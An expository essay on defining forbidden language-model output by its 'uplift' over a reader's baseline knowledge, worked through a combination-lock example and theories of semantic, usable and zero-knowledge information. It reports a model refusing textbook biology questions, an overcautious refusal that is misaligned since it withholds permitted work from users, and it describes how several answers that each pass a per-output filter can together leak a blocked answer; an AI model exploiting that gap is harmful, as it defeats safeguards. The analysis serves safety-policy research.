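# Defining forbidden AI output by the information it adds to what a reader could already obtain

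## What it means to define forbidden text by what it adds

A company that runs a language model has to decide which text the model should refuse to write. It can draw up a list of forbidden subjects, or it can compare the text with what the reader could already find in books, through search engines or elsewhere, and forbid it only if it would make that reader more able to do some specified dangerous thing. People who work on AI safety call this increase in ability *uplift*. The *baseline* is what the reader knows or could obtain without the text. In a typical wording, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure the advantage that a determined user gains from a model relative to "open-source documents, search engines, and commodity software already available".

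The idea is older than chatbots. Officials have argued for decades about whether a collection of public documents can amount to a secret, and computer scientists have a theory of how much a program reveals about a password when it rejects a wrong guess. Both are relevant to language models.

### What goes wrong with a list of topics

A list of forbidden topics also blocks textbook facts. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher complains that Anthropic's model Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA and about what a k-mer is (a run of k letters in a genetic sequence), yet in the same week freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. A later version, Opus 5.5, refused to summarise research on a method for clearing human cells out of patient samples. Every other model in the comparison answered, including several that anyone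 can download, and one of those wrote a complete report for five cents, so the refusal did not keep the information from anyone. One blog post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but explaining the structure of DNA adds nothing to what a reader could already find in a library.

The same list can also let through too much. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that a filter that judges answers one at a time can pass all of them even if together they supply the answer it is meant to block. American secrecy rules have long covered this problem. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the presidential order on classified information published by the Information Security Oversight Office, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association that merits secrecy and that they don't reveal separately.

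*Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991), written at a US nuclear site in Oak Ridge, disputes the rule that a compilation can be classified when none of its pieces are. Quist argued that if unclassified pieces assemble into a secret, one of the pieces should have been classified in the first place. The Department of Defense had sometimes classified lists of unclassified report titles because the lists showed where military research was heading. Quist replied that an adversary can collect titles too. On this view, assembly alone adds nothing, and a compilation deserves separate treatment only if the compiler has added something of substance, such as an expert's judgement about which figures to trust. Quist did not use the word "baseline", but the argument compares a compilation with what an adversary could already obtain.

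A more basic reason to look past the text is that instructions do harm only through what a reader does with them. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teaming, the practice of trying to provoke a model into producing harmful output, usually stops once the output appears, without anyone checking whether a person could have used it or how far they would have got with an ordinary web search.

(Some text does hurt people without anyone acting on it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example of a health diagnosis that distresses the patient. Uplift is the wrong tool for harms like that. The same work quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Note that this definition contains no baseline, so a chemistry primer could qualify.)

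Guaranteed safe AI is a research programme that aims to prove mathematically that a system keeps to a written safety specification. Its researchers also want a better definition, because they need a formal statement of harm and "avoid dangerous chemistry" is too informal.

### The general form and its four blanks

Stripped down, the definition is a subtraction:

> uplift = (ability at the target with the baseline and the output) − (ability at the target with the baseline alone)

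Defining forbidden text by what it adds can't settle any case until someone specifies who the reader is, what counts as already obtainable, which ability is of concern, and how to measure that ability. Much of the disagreement about what counts as harmful text comes from people making these choices differently, often without saying so.

How much a text adds depends on the reader, since a virologist and a first-year student will not gain the same amount from the same page. One company's threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses two readers: a non-expert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a "moderately skilled actor" for hacking. Glukhov and colleagues use a language model as the reader, which lets them extract its beliefs as probabilities.

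The baseline causes more trouble because sources define it differently. The same company threshold subtracts "other publicly available research or tools", while *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. These baselines differ because publicly available tools include downloadable models. If a closed model gives an answer that a downloadable one would also have given, it adds nothing against the first baseline but may add a great deal against the second. *WildSEEK* (2026) includes a rubric for grading models' answers, under which an answer fails if it leaves a malicious reader "measurably closer to their goal" than they were when they asked. Read literally, this counts helpful information as added by the model even if the reader could have looked it up but had not yet done so.

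The target capability can be anything from answering a multiple-choice question to producing and deploying a weapon. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people produce and deploy a weapon, so trials that compare people using a model with people using only the internet, such as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), use safer laboratory tasks as stand-ins.

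The formula above subtracts, but Vaccaro and colleagues calculate an uplift ratio by dividing a person's performance with AI by their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means no help, and 5 means five times the performance. If the person could do nothing unaided, the ratio is infinite, which they propose to treat as a warning flag for a new capability. The choice between dividing and subtracting affects how a result looks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, which is a gain of about 12 percentage points by subtraction and more than a tripling by division.

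Even a settled measure of uplift needs a cut-off. The company threshold forbids "material" uplift, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises it for leaving "material" undefined. Measured uplift can also be negative, when the output makes its reader worse at the task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

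### A lock with a thousand codes

A three-digit combination lock is a harmless numerical example. It has 1,000 possible codes, all equally likely, and a public leaflet gives the first digit. The reader wants to open the lock, the leaflet is the baseline, and opening the lock is the target capability.

Probability here means degree of belief. *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, explains that the probability someone gives a code corresponds roughly to how much money they should be willing to bet on it. A reader's probabilities before seeing an output are the *prior*, and their probabilities afterwards are the *posterior*. A reader who has the leaflet has a prior of 1/100 for each of the 100 codes that begin with the right digit, and zero for the other 900.

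*Entropy* measures, in bits, how uncertain the reader is. It is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes/no questions needed to find the answer. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. When all the answers are equally likely, entropy is log₂ of the number of answers. A thousand equally likely codes have an entropy of log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, and the hundred that remain after the leaflet have an entropy of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits.

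Suppose a language model produces *output A*, which repeats the leaflet. The reader still has 100 possible codes, so A adds 0 bits. (A reader who had never picked up the leaflet would learn 3.32 bits from A. Those bits count only if the baseline is what the reader knows, and most people who want this definition mean what the reader could obtain.) *Output B* gives the second digit. Ten codes remain and the entropy falls to 3.32 bits, so B adds 6.64 − 3.32 = 3.32 bits. The chance of a correct first guess rises from 1/100 to 1/10.

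*Mutual information* is the average number of bits an output removes, taken over every output that was possible. Suppose an output only answers the question "is the second digit 7?". One time in ten the answer is yes, which removes 3.32 bits. Nine times in ten it is no, which leaves 90 of the 100 codes and removes 0.15 bits. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits. A rule that limits mutual information would therefore treat this output as nearly harmless, although one reader in ten learns as much from it as from B.

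*Divergence* measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The usual version, relative entropy, takes each possible answer, multiplies its posterior probability by the logarithm of posterior over prior, and adds up the results. For output B that is 10 × (1/10) × log₂ (0.1 / 0.01) = 3.32 bits. Swapping the two distributions would make the figure infinite, because the prior gave weight to 90 codes that the posterior rules out.

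B adds 3.32 bits, but the same number of bits can add different amounts of danger. Each of the three digits is worth 3.32 bits and multiplies the chance of a correct first guess by ten. The leaflet raised that chance from 1/1,000 to 1/100, B raises it to 1/10, and the last digit makes it certain. The increases are 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9, so a burglar with a single try would value the three digits very differently.

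Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) start from this kind of mismatch in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, noting that entropy can stay high while one value is very likely. Suppose a reader gives one of a thousand codes a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 999. The entropy is 5.98 bits, about the same as for 63 equally likely codes, but the first guess succeeds half the time rather than one time in 63. They conclude that no single measure suits every situation. An attacker with one try, an attacker with three and an attacker who needs only part of the secret call for different measures, and in each case one can compare the values before and after disclosure by subtraction or division. For forbidden text, this means nobody can fill in the fourth blank without first describing what the dangerous reader is trying to do and how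 many attempts they get.

*Composition* is what happens to a guarantee when a reader combines several outputs that each satisfy it. For example, a limit of 4 bits per output would allow both B and another output that gives the third digit, and a reader who combined them could open the lock.

### A lock whose code anyone could work out

With the first lock, everyone can agree about A and B once the blanks are filled. Agreement is harder with a second lock, which also has 1,000 possible codes. Its manufacturer has published the rule that turns the serial number on the case into the code, but a person applying the rule by hand would need a month.

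*Output C* does the calculation and prints the correct code. One can argue that it adds no information, because the public material already determines the code, so the entropy given that material was zero before the model wrote anything. One can argue equally well that it adds 9.97 bits, because a reader who had not done the calculation would have given each code a probability of 1/1,000 and can now open the lock.

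Quist met the same puzzle in the secrecy rules. Some people favoured a "substantial effort" exception, which would allow officials to classify a compilation of public facts if an adversary would have to work hard to reproduce it. The exception has some logic, since an adversary who spends resources on the compilation cannot spend them on something worse, but Quist rejected it. The disagreement may depend partly on how the target capability is defined. C makes little difference to whether a reader can open the lock at all, but a very large one to whether they can open it this afternoon.

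*Output D* confidently states a wrong code for the second lock. Suppose the reader has not done the calculation, comes to believe D at 90%, and spreads the remaining 10% over the other 999 codes. Entropy drops from 9.97 bits to 1.47, so by that measure D has supplied 8.50 bits, far more than B did. But the reader's probability for the true code has fallen from 1/1,000 to about 1/10,000, a loss of 3.32 bits.

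Clarkson and colleagues would favor the second figure. In their example, the password is C, but an attacker is 98% sure that it is A and gives 1% each to B and C. The attacker tries A, fails, and now gives B and C 50% each. The attacker is much nearer the truth, but entropy has risen from 0.16 bits to 1, so a measure of uncertainty would show no leak. They propose measuring accuracy instead, which gives a gain of 5.64 bits for that attacker and a negative number, meaning misinformation, for the reader of D. Someone who cares about honesty has a reason to forbid D, but someone whose only aim is to keep the lock shut does not. The damage may not last, because a reader who tries the wrong code and finds the lock still shut has 999 codes left, the same as after any other failed guess.

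## Semantic information: how much a sentence adds to what is known

Output C contained the code of a lock whose manufacturer had already published everything needed to work it out. One could argue that it added either nothing or 9.97 bits. Under a theory from the 1950s, it definitely added nothing. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) presented this theory in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* as a way to measure how much information a sentence carries about the world. Engineers already had Claude Shannon's theory of communication, but it deals with how rare a signal is, and Shannon deliberately left out what the signal means.

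People who talk about the information in a sentence often mean what it adds to something else, usually to everything the receiver knew beforehand. Carnap and Bar-Hillel turned this into a definition:

> In(j/i) = In(i.j) − In(i)

Here i is the earlier knowledge, j is the new sentence, and i.j is the two together. The same subtraction defines uplift, with ability in place of information. Somebody still has to choose the baseline i, but the rest can then be calculated.

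### A census of three people

Putting numbers on the definition requires a list of the ways the world could be. Carnap and Bar-Hillel used a census of three inhabitants, a, b and c, that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. That makes six yes/no facts and 2⁶ = 64 possible results. They called a complete description of one result a *state-description*. The content of a sentence is the set of states it rules out. For example, "a is male and young, and b is female and young" leaves only c undecided, so it fits 4 states and rules out 60.

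Each state gets a probability, and m(i) is the total probability of the states in which sentence i is true. There are two measures of amount:

> cont(i) = 1 − m(i)
>
> inf(i) = −log₂ m(i)

The measure cont is the total probability of the possibilities that the sentence rules out, while inf is measured in bits. Subtracting the value for i from the value for i.j gives the relative versions, cont(j/i) = m(i) − m(i.j) and inf(j/i) = log₂ m(i) − log₂ m(i.j).

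Suppose a census-taker knows that a and b are male and then learns that c is male too. Of the 64 states, 16 fit the earlier knowledge and 8 of those also fit the new sentence. If all states are equally likely, the new sentence has a relative cont of 16/64 − 8/64 = 0.125 and a relative inf of log₂ (16/8) = 1 bit.

On the first lock, inf gives 3.32 bits for each digit, but cont would be a very bad measure of danger. The first digit rules out 900 of the original 1,000 codes, the second rules out 90 and the third rules out 9, so their cont values are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009. But a burglar with a single try gains least from the first digit and most from the third. A rule based on cont would restrict the first digit most and barely restrict the one that opens the lock. Carnap and Bar-Hillel introduced inf because they had noticed a milder form of this problem, in which each of a series of unrelated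 facts counts for half as much as the one before. They kept both measures because they had concluded that people's intuitions about "amount of information" are inconsistent and that no single measure could satisfy all of them.

inf has an odd property of its own, which matters for composition. Suppose an object belongs to one of 64 equally likely kinds. One sentence says that it is among kinds 1 to 32. Another says that it is either kind 1 or one of kinds 34 to 64. Each sentence on its own halves the possibilities and so carries 1 bit, but together they leave only kind 1, which is 6 bits. Whichever sentence arrives second adds 5 bits. A filter that allowed 2 bits per answer and ignored what the reader had already seen would pass both.

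Quist's view that one of the pieces must itself deserve secrecy is hard to apply here because the two are equally revealing. But if both sentences are already public, i contains both, so a text that puts them side by side adds zero information. Quist reaches the same conclusion.

A company often has to decide what a model may answer before seeing the answer, so it needs to estimate how much information the possible answers would add on average. Carnap and Bar-Hillel gave the example of a man called Jones, who is bright, average or dull with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The uncertainty about his intelligence is 1.5 bits. Jones takes a test that is only loosely related to intelligence, and its result is expected to add 0.25 bits, so they called the test "a pretty poor one". This expected gain is mutual information, calculated from degrees of rational belief instead of the frequencies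 that engineers use.

### The reader who knows all of mathematics

These calculations assume that the reader is what Carnap and Bar-Hillel called an "ideal" receiver, someone with a perfect memory who knows all of logic and mathematics and every logical consequence of the facts they have. For this reader, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information. It is true in every possible state, so it rules out nothing, and both cont and inf are zero. A theorem of geometry likewise adds nothing if the reader already has the axioms.

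Both relative measures are also zero for output C. Every state that fits the baseline already contains that code, so m(i.j) equals m(i).

The same is true of much of what people want from a language model. If a model is given forty public papers and draws a conclusion that follows from them jointly, the conclusion adds nothing, and neither does a correct calculation from a public formula. This is a serious defect in a definition of forbidden text, because working things out may be the most useful thing a model does for a reader who would otherwise need a month to do it. Taken strictly, the definition might forbid almost nothing. If a model has learned only from public text, an ideal reader of the same text would have no reason to believe anything the model wrote that the text didn't already support.

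Carnap and Bar-Hillel treated their receiver as an idealization, like the ideal gas of physics, which is useful although no such gas exists. They allowed that in another sense the information in a multiplication "for some people, might even be rather high". They called this psychological information and left it out of the theory.

Philosophers call the gap the *scandal of deduction*. If the conclusion of a valid argument adds nothing to its premises, it is hard to explain why anyone bothers to prove theorems. The name comes from Jaakko Hintikka, whose attempted solution the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) calls "technically heroic if ultimately unsuccessful". *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited* (de Medeiros, 2026) describes a later approach by Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi, based on whether the reader could extract the conclusion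 with a feasible amount of computation. That seems a much better question to ask about C. Computer scientists have developed measures for readers who cannot compute everything.

The ideal receiver, a reader who has drawn every conclusion from the public record, is still useful. If a text adds something even for this reader, it contains a claim that the public record does not settle, so it is more than a compilation. A score of zero is much weaker evidence, since the text could still save somebody years of work.

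### Contradictions and wrong codes

The sentence "a is male and a is not male" is true in none of the 64 states, so it rules out all of them. Its cont is 1, the maximum, and its inf is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, writing that such a sentence "is too informative to be true". They were measuring how much a sentence claims, whether or not it is true.

The relative version is worse for defining forbidden text, because it also gives an infinite score to anything that contradicts the reader's earlier knowledge. Output D, the wrong code for the second lock, contradicts the published rule and the serial number, so inf(D/i) is infinite, while the correct code in C scores zero. A limit on inf would therefore forbid the wrong code and allow the correct one. If the baseline is a reader who knows only that there are 1,000 codes, C and D score 9.97 bits each, which is hardly better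 because a limit would treat them the same. Unlike the accuracy measure of Clarkson and colleagues, inf does not depend on which state is true.

In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, Floridi proposed fixing the paradox by requiring information to be true. On this view, false information is not a kind of information, just as a false policeman is not a kind of policeman, so D contains no information.

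Floridi also gave a formula for how informative a statement is, using a model with the same 64 states. It uses the statement's discrepancy, ϑ, which measures how far the statement is from a complete and correct description of the actual situation, where ϑ is 0. For a statement that is true but vague, ϑ is the share of the 64 states that it fits. For a false statement, ϑ is minus the share of its component claims that are wrong. Tautologies get +1 and contradictions get −1. Informativeness is 1 − ϑ², so both score zero, as Floridi wanted.

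A complete description with one error among its six facts has ϑ = −1/6 and scores 0.97. A true statement that fits 15 of the 64 states has ϑ = 0.23 and scores 0.95. The false statement therefore counts as slightly more informative, even though Floridi denies that it is information at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that makes this ranking sound reasonable. A caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend would much rather hear the false statement "201 people will come" than the true statement "between 100 and 200 people will come".

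Floridi's components are yes/no facts, so applying the formula to D requires a small adaptation, which is to count each digit of the code as one claim. A code with one wrong digit then scores 0.89, and a code with three wrong digits scores zero. How much the code with one wrong digit helps the burglar depends on what else the burglar knows. A burglar who knows that exactly one digit is wrong has only 27 codes left to try, but one who trusts D tries one code and fails.

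Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, argues that the formula does not remove the paradox. A contradiction always contains at least one true part, so counting errors can never bring it down to −1. For example, "a is male and a is not male" has one error in two claims, which gives ϑ = −1/2 and a score of 0.75. This objection is not decisive, because Floridi assigned −1 to contradictions directly and offered the error count only for statements that could have been true. Coghill's second objection is harder to answer, because a statement that could have been true but is wrong in every part also gets −1, although Floridi's own conditions require it to stay above −1. D with three wrong digits is such a statement, so it scores the same as a contradiction. That may still be the right score for someone who only wants the lock to stay shut.

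In Coghill's replacement, a statement and its negation are equally informative. The example is the old puzzle of two doors and two guards, one of whom always lies. If you know which guard is the liar, his answer is as useful as the truth-teller's. But suppose the code to a lock is 427 and a text states that it is not 427. A burglar who knows the text is false can open the lock, while one who believes it rules out the correct code. The score is the same in both cases, so a company cannot use it to judge whether the text is dangerous.

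A more basic reason to doubt that truth is the right test for forbidden text is that false statements can be useful. de Medeiros points out that physicists rely on ideal gases and frictionless planes, which are false as descriptions of anything real and which Floridi would have to call pseudo-information. Dangerous advice can also be false but useful. A rule of thumb may be strictly false and still work well, and a locksmith may be able to correct a slip in otherwise good instructions. Dropping the truth requirement also makes sense if the concern is what readers do, since *Information and Veridicality* (2022) argues that the requirement fails once information has to help explain human cognition. D is harmless because it does not help anyone open the lock, and its falsity matters only because it causes this.

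### Measuring information by its effect

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define meaningful information by how it helps a system survive in its environment. For example, the system could be a bird that remembers where it hid food, and the environment its forest. If many such birds were moved at random into one another's forests, each bird would still have memories and each forest would still have food, but the memories would no longer match the forest. A year later, more of the birds would have died than if they had stayed, and the size of that difference is the value of the information.

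Formally, they replace the joint distribution of system and environment, p(x,y), with the product p(x)p(y), which removes every correlation between the two. They let the actual version and this scrambled version run for a chosen time τ, and compare:

> value of information = V(actual, at time τ) − V(scrambled, at time τ)

V is the *viability function*, which measures how well the system keeps itself in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use minus the entropy of the system's state, because a living thing can survive in only a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take. Swapping rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many crumble within a year, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value. The value can also be negative, as with a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it.

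They can also identify which information matters. Suppose food is in one of two places and an animal knows which, but also has 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. Only the one bit about the food is meaningful. To find it, they consider every way of partly scrambling the correlation between the animal and its surroundings, and pick the one that destroys the most information without reducing viability. The information that remains is the meaningful part. A company might want to do the same with a long answer, so that it could cut the one sentence that matters and leave the rest.

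As it stands, though, the theory assigns value to a lock code only if opening the lock helps the reader survive, so a warning about thin ice would score higher than most lock codes. To use the theory for forbidden text, one would have to replace "staying in existence" with a harmful goal, such as "the lock is open by this evening". This adaptation goes against the purpose of the original theory. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a measure that would apply to any physical system. They knew that economists value information by a goal assigned from outside, such as a trader's profit, and objected that the meaning then belongs to the scientist who chose the goal. A company deciding what to forbid doesn't need such a general measure and has good reason to choose the goal itself.

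Other work already varies the goal, though the goals are harmless. In *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025), a stock prediction is valuable to the person who makes money from it. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) values a computation by how much better an agent does after acting on the result, and allows for several kinds of viability. C gets no credit of this kind when the receiver is ideal.

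We can try the adapted measure on all four outputs. Suppose the reader has one try this afternoon and trusts the output unless it conflicts with the leaflet. "Scrambled" means the reader gets the corresponding output for another lock.

| Output | Chance of opening the lock with the real output | Chance with a scrambled output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (repeats the leaflet) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
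| B (second digit) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| C (correct code, worked out from public facts) | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| D (wrong code) | 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 |

This ordering is much more sensible than the one inf gives. It also makes the deadline explicit, as τ. If the reader has a month and can try again, even a reader with a scrambled code will eventually do the calculation and open the lock, so the value of C falls to zero.

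However, a scrambled output can mislead the reader, so it is a different baseline from no output. Suppose the second lock jams permanently after one wrong try, and the reader has a month. A patient reader with no output does the calculation and opens the lock, while a trusting reader given another lock's code almost certainly jams it. Scrambling would still give C a value of 0.999, even though the reader would have succeeded without C. Uplift should be measured against an unaided reader.

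Scrambling is also easier in a mathematical model than with people. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) worked out the definition for foraging agents in such a model, where one can rerun the same situation with part of the information scrambled. Researchers can't rerun a burglary with the same burglar under identical conditions, so with human readers they have to compare groups.

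### Real text and real probabilities

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's relative measure is exact, and using it requires writing down the baseline. But their results hold for a language far too simple for the texts in question, with a finite number of names and of simple properties such as "male" and "young". A recipe is mostly quantities and ordered steps, but this language can't express a length or a mass, and they left the order of things to later work. They also dealt only with statements. An instruction such as "turn the first dial to 4" is neither true nor false, although one can usually reword it as a claim about what will happen.

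Hintikka extended the theory to full predicate logic, which can also express relations between things, but the states are still hard to list. Even in the simple language, 100 things with 20 properties each give 2²⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with over 600 digits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sentences of English require infinitely many possible worlds. Ordinary sentences can also fail to pick out a definite situation. De Medeiros gives the example "The average European household consumes 4,200 kWh of electricity per year". The average household is not an actual household, so it is unclear which situation Floridi's formula should compare the sentence with.

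Even when people agree on the list of possible states, they can disagree about their probabilities. In the census, learning that c is male after learning that a and b are male added 1 bit, because all 64 states were equally likely. Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought this assumption unsuitable for science, since a reader who makes it can never learn from experience. They also tried giving equal probability to each of the 20 possible tallies of young men, old men, young women and old women, then dividing it equally among the states that produce that tally. This makes communities whose members are alike more probable. The probability that a and b are male becomes 0.3 and the probability that all three are male becomes 0.2, so learning that c is male now adds log₂ (0.3/0.2) = 0.58 bits. A limit of 0.75 bits would therefore forbid the sentence "c is male" under the first assignment but allow it under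 the second.

The gap between the two readers grows with experience. If all ten individuals observed so far have had some property, learning that an eleventh has it too gives 1 bit to the reader who never generalises and 0.13 bits to the one who does. Which reader a company should have in mind depends on who its actual readers are and can't be settled by logic.

A language model can assign a probability to any text, but that is the probability of a wording, and the probabilities missing from the theory are those of states of the world. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports that language models' probabilities confirm Shannon's old estimate that printed English carries about 1 bit per letter, out of a possible 4.8. Those bits measure how unpredictable the wording is, so misspelling "the code is 427" could raise the number of bits without telling the burglar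 anything more.

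## Readers with limited computing power: usable information and zero knowledge

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's ideal receiver had already worked out the code of the second lock, so that receiver learned nothing from output C. A burglar with one free afternoon can't work out the code. Computer scientists have two ways to measure what such a reader gains from a text. *Usable information*, from machine learning, measures how much better the reader can predict the answer after seeing the text. *Knowledge complexity*, from cryptography, measures how much help or luck the reader would have needed to produce the text without seeing it.

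### Usable information

In Shannon's theory, a spy who intercepts encrypted messages has as much information about the enemy's plans as someone who reads them in plain text, because the theory assumes unlimited computing power, which would be enough to decrypt them. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure by which the spy has almost no information about the plans.

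They limit the reader to a family V of predictors. A predictor is any rule that takes some evidence x and gives a probability to each possible answer y. V might be all neural networks of a certain design, or all the calculations that a person can finish in an afternoon. The *predictive entropy* is the average surprise, in bits, of the best predictor in the family:

> H_V(Y|X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any predictor f in V achieves

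Here f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the true answer after seeing x. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a reader who sees nothing, and usable information is the difference:

> I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, these become ordinary entropy and mutual information. Then no calculation on X can increase the information it carries about Y, a theorem called the data processing inequality. The theorem fails when V is a limited family. Decrypting the messages raises their usable information from about zero to a large amount but leaves their Shannon information unchanged. A language model that does a month of arithmetic for its reader creates usable information in the same way.

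To apply this to C, suppose there are many locks of the second kind, each with its own serial number, and that nothing a person can do in an afternoon with the serial number and the published rule beats guessing. For a reader with only an afternoon, the predictive entropy is 9.97 bits before C and zero after it, so C adds 9.97 bits. C adds nothing for a reader with a month, because the predictive entropy was already zero. The two answers that seemed to conflict earlier are therefore both correct, but for different readers.

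A more capable reader doesn't always gain more. Enlarging V can only lower the predictive entropy, but it does so both before and after the output, so the difference can grow or shrink. Suppose an output explains a mathematical shortcut through the manufacturer's rule. A novice can't follow the shortcut and someone with a fast enough computer never needed it, so neither gains anything. A mathematician can use it this afternoon and gains 9.97 bits. A company that tested only novices and the best-equipped experts would conclude that the output was harmless.

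### Beyond a baseline, and for a single output

The calculation for C compared a reader who has the serial number and C with a reader who has only the serial number. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, gave this comparison a formal definition:

> I_V(X→Y | baseline) = H_V(Y | baseline) − H_V(Y | baseline and X)

Scoring the output and the baseline separately and subtracting one score from the other gives a different result from the conditional formula. On the first lock, the leaflet and output B each provide 3.32 bits on their own, so the difference is zero. But they reveal different digits, so a reader who already has the leaflet gains another 3.32 bits from B, which is the figure the conditional formula gives. A trial that gave one group only a chatbot and the other only the internet could have the same problem, because the two groups might do equally well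 even if people with both would do much better.

Hewitt and colleagues studied what the layers of a neural network encode about grammar. The second layer of a network called ELMo seemed to hold 0.04 bits less about parts of speech than the first when they subtracted separate scores, but only 0.02 bits less when they conditioned on the baseline.

All these quantities are averages, and a company often has to judge one particular output. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined a pointwise version:

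> PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here g is the best predictor without the evidence and g′ is the best predictor with it. The score can be negative, as it is for output D, the wrong code. Suppose a language model gets the code right for nine locks in ten, so the best predictor gives any code the model prints a probability of 0.9. A correct code then scores log₂ (0.9/0.001) = 9.81 bits and a wrong one scores −3.32 bits, for an average of 8.50 bits over all the locks. The two earlier figures for D are this average, which is what a reader can expect from the model's codes in general, and the −3.32 bits that D itself provides.

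A text's pointwise score therefore depends on the other texts it is grouped with. If the model always guessed, the best predictor would ignore its output and D would score zero.

The score also depends on the reader, more for some tasks than for others. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that different language models largely agreed about which items were easy in a test of whether one sentence implies another (correlations above 0.80), but agreed much less in a test of whether a sentence is grammatical (0.40 to 0.65). *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) compared machines with people, using over six million product listings on the shopping site Etsy. After ChatGPT's release, the information that listings carried about an AI agent's selection decisions rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible rise. A study with human readers found little or no change in what people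 could use. This result is a reason for caution about using a language model as a stand-in for a human reader, as Glukhov and colleagues do, although shopping is very different from weapons.

### When there is only one lock

Usable information gives a strange result when the dangerous thing is a single fixed fact. The formula uses the best predictor in the family without accounting for how anyone would find it. If there were only one lock and its code were 427, the family would include a predictor that always answers 427. The predictive entropy would be zero before the reader saw any output, so no output could add usable information. The calculation for C needed many locks for this reason, but the instructions for one particular weapon are more like a single lock.

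Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, revise the measure in a way that helps with this, although they had a different purpose. They charge for the predictor as well. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

> (length of P in bits) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X))

The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is whatever still looks random to an observer with that much time. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity*, which is the structure the observer can extract. If a program stores a secret, the secret's bits now count toward the program's length. A three-digit code adds only about 10 bits, far fewer than the fixed overhead of writing any program, so the remedy works better for long secrets.

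Finzi and colleagues wanted to explain why models learn more from some training data than from other data. One of their examples is a generator that stretches a short random seed into a long string of digits. The Shannon entropy of the string is only the length of the seed. But nearly every digit looks random to an observer who has limited time and doesn't have the seed, so the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the string, while the epiplexity is close to zero.

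The distinction could matter for forbidden text. Suppose one output lists the codes of a million locks and another explains the shortcut. To a burglar in a hurry, the list is almost entirely random digits, which don't help with a lock that isn't on it, while the shortcut works on every lock the manufacturer makes. But epiplexity alone can't be used to identify dangerous text, because it isn't defined in terms of any task. A good chess manual might have as much of it as a good manual on lock-picking.

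### What a simulator could have written

Cryptographers start from the text instead of the answer. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, asked how much people learn from a proof beyond the fact that the theorem is true. They argued that a message conveys knowledge only if it contains "the output of an unfeasible computation", something its recipient could not have worked out. A hundred random bits carry a hundred bits of information but no knowledge, because the recipient could have produced them by tossing a coin. Goldreich and Petrank (1997), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, describe a message that, like Output C, adds knowledge but no information. If Alice sends Bob the prime factors of a large number he already has, she adds no information, because the number determines its factors, but Bob can now do many things he could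 not do before.

The test uses a *simulator*, an efficient program that has everything the recipient has but no access to the sender. If the simulator can produce conversations that look like the real ones, the real conversations are *zero-knowledge*. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a reporter deciding whether to call a police officer about a crime, who has no need to call if he or she could write the same conversation at home.

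A proof can pass this test. For example, suppose a prover wants to convince a verifier that two networks of dots and lines are the same except for how the dots are labelled.

1. The prover scrambles the first network at random and sends the result.
2. The verifier picks network 1 or network 2 at random.
3. The prover shows how the scrambled network matches the one that the verifier picked.

If the two original networks differ, the prover fails at least half the time, so passing many rounds is convincing evidence that they match. A simulator without access to the relabelling can produce the same transcripts. It guesses which network the verifier will pick and scrambles that one. If the guess is wrong, it discards the attempt and tries again. The verifier ends up convinced that the networks match without learning anything about how they match.

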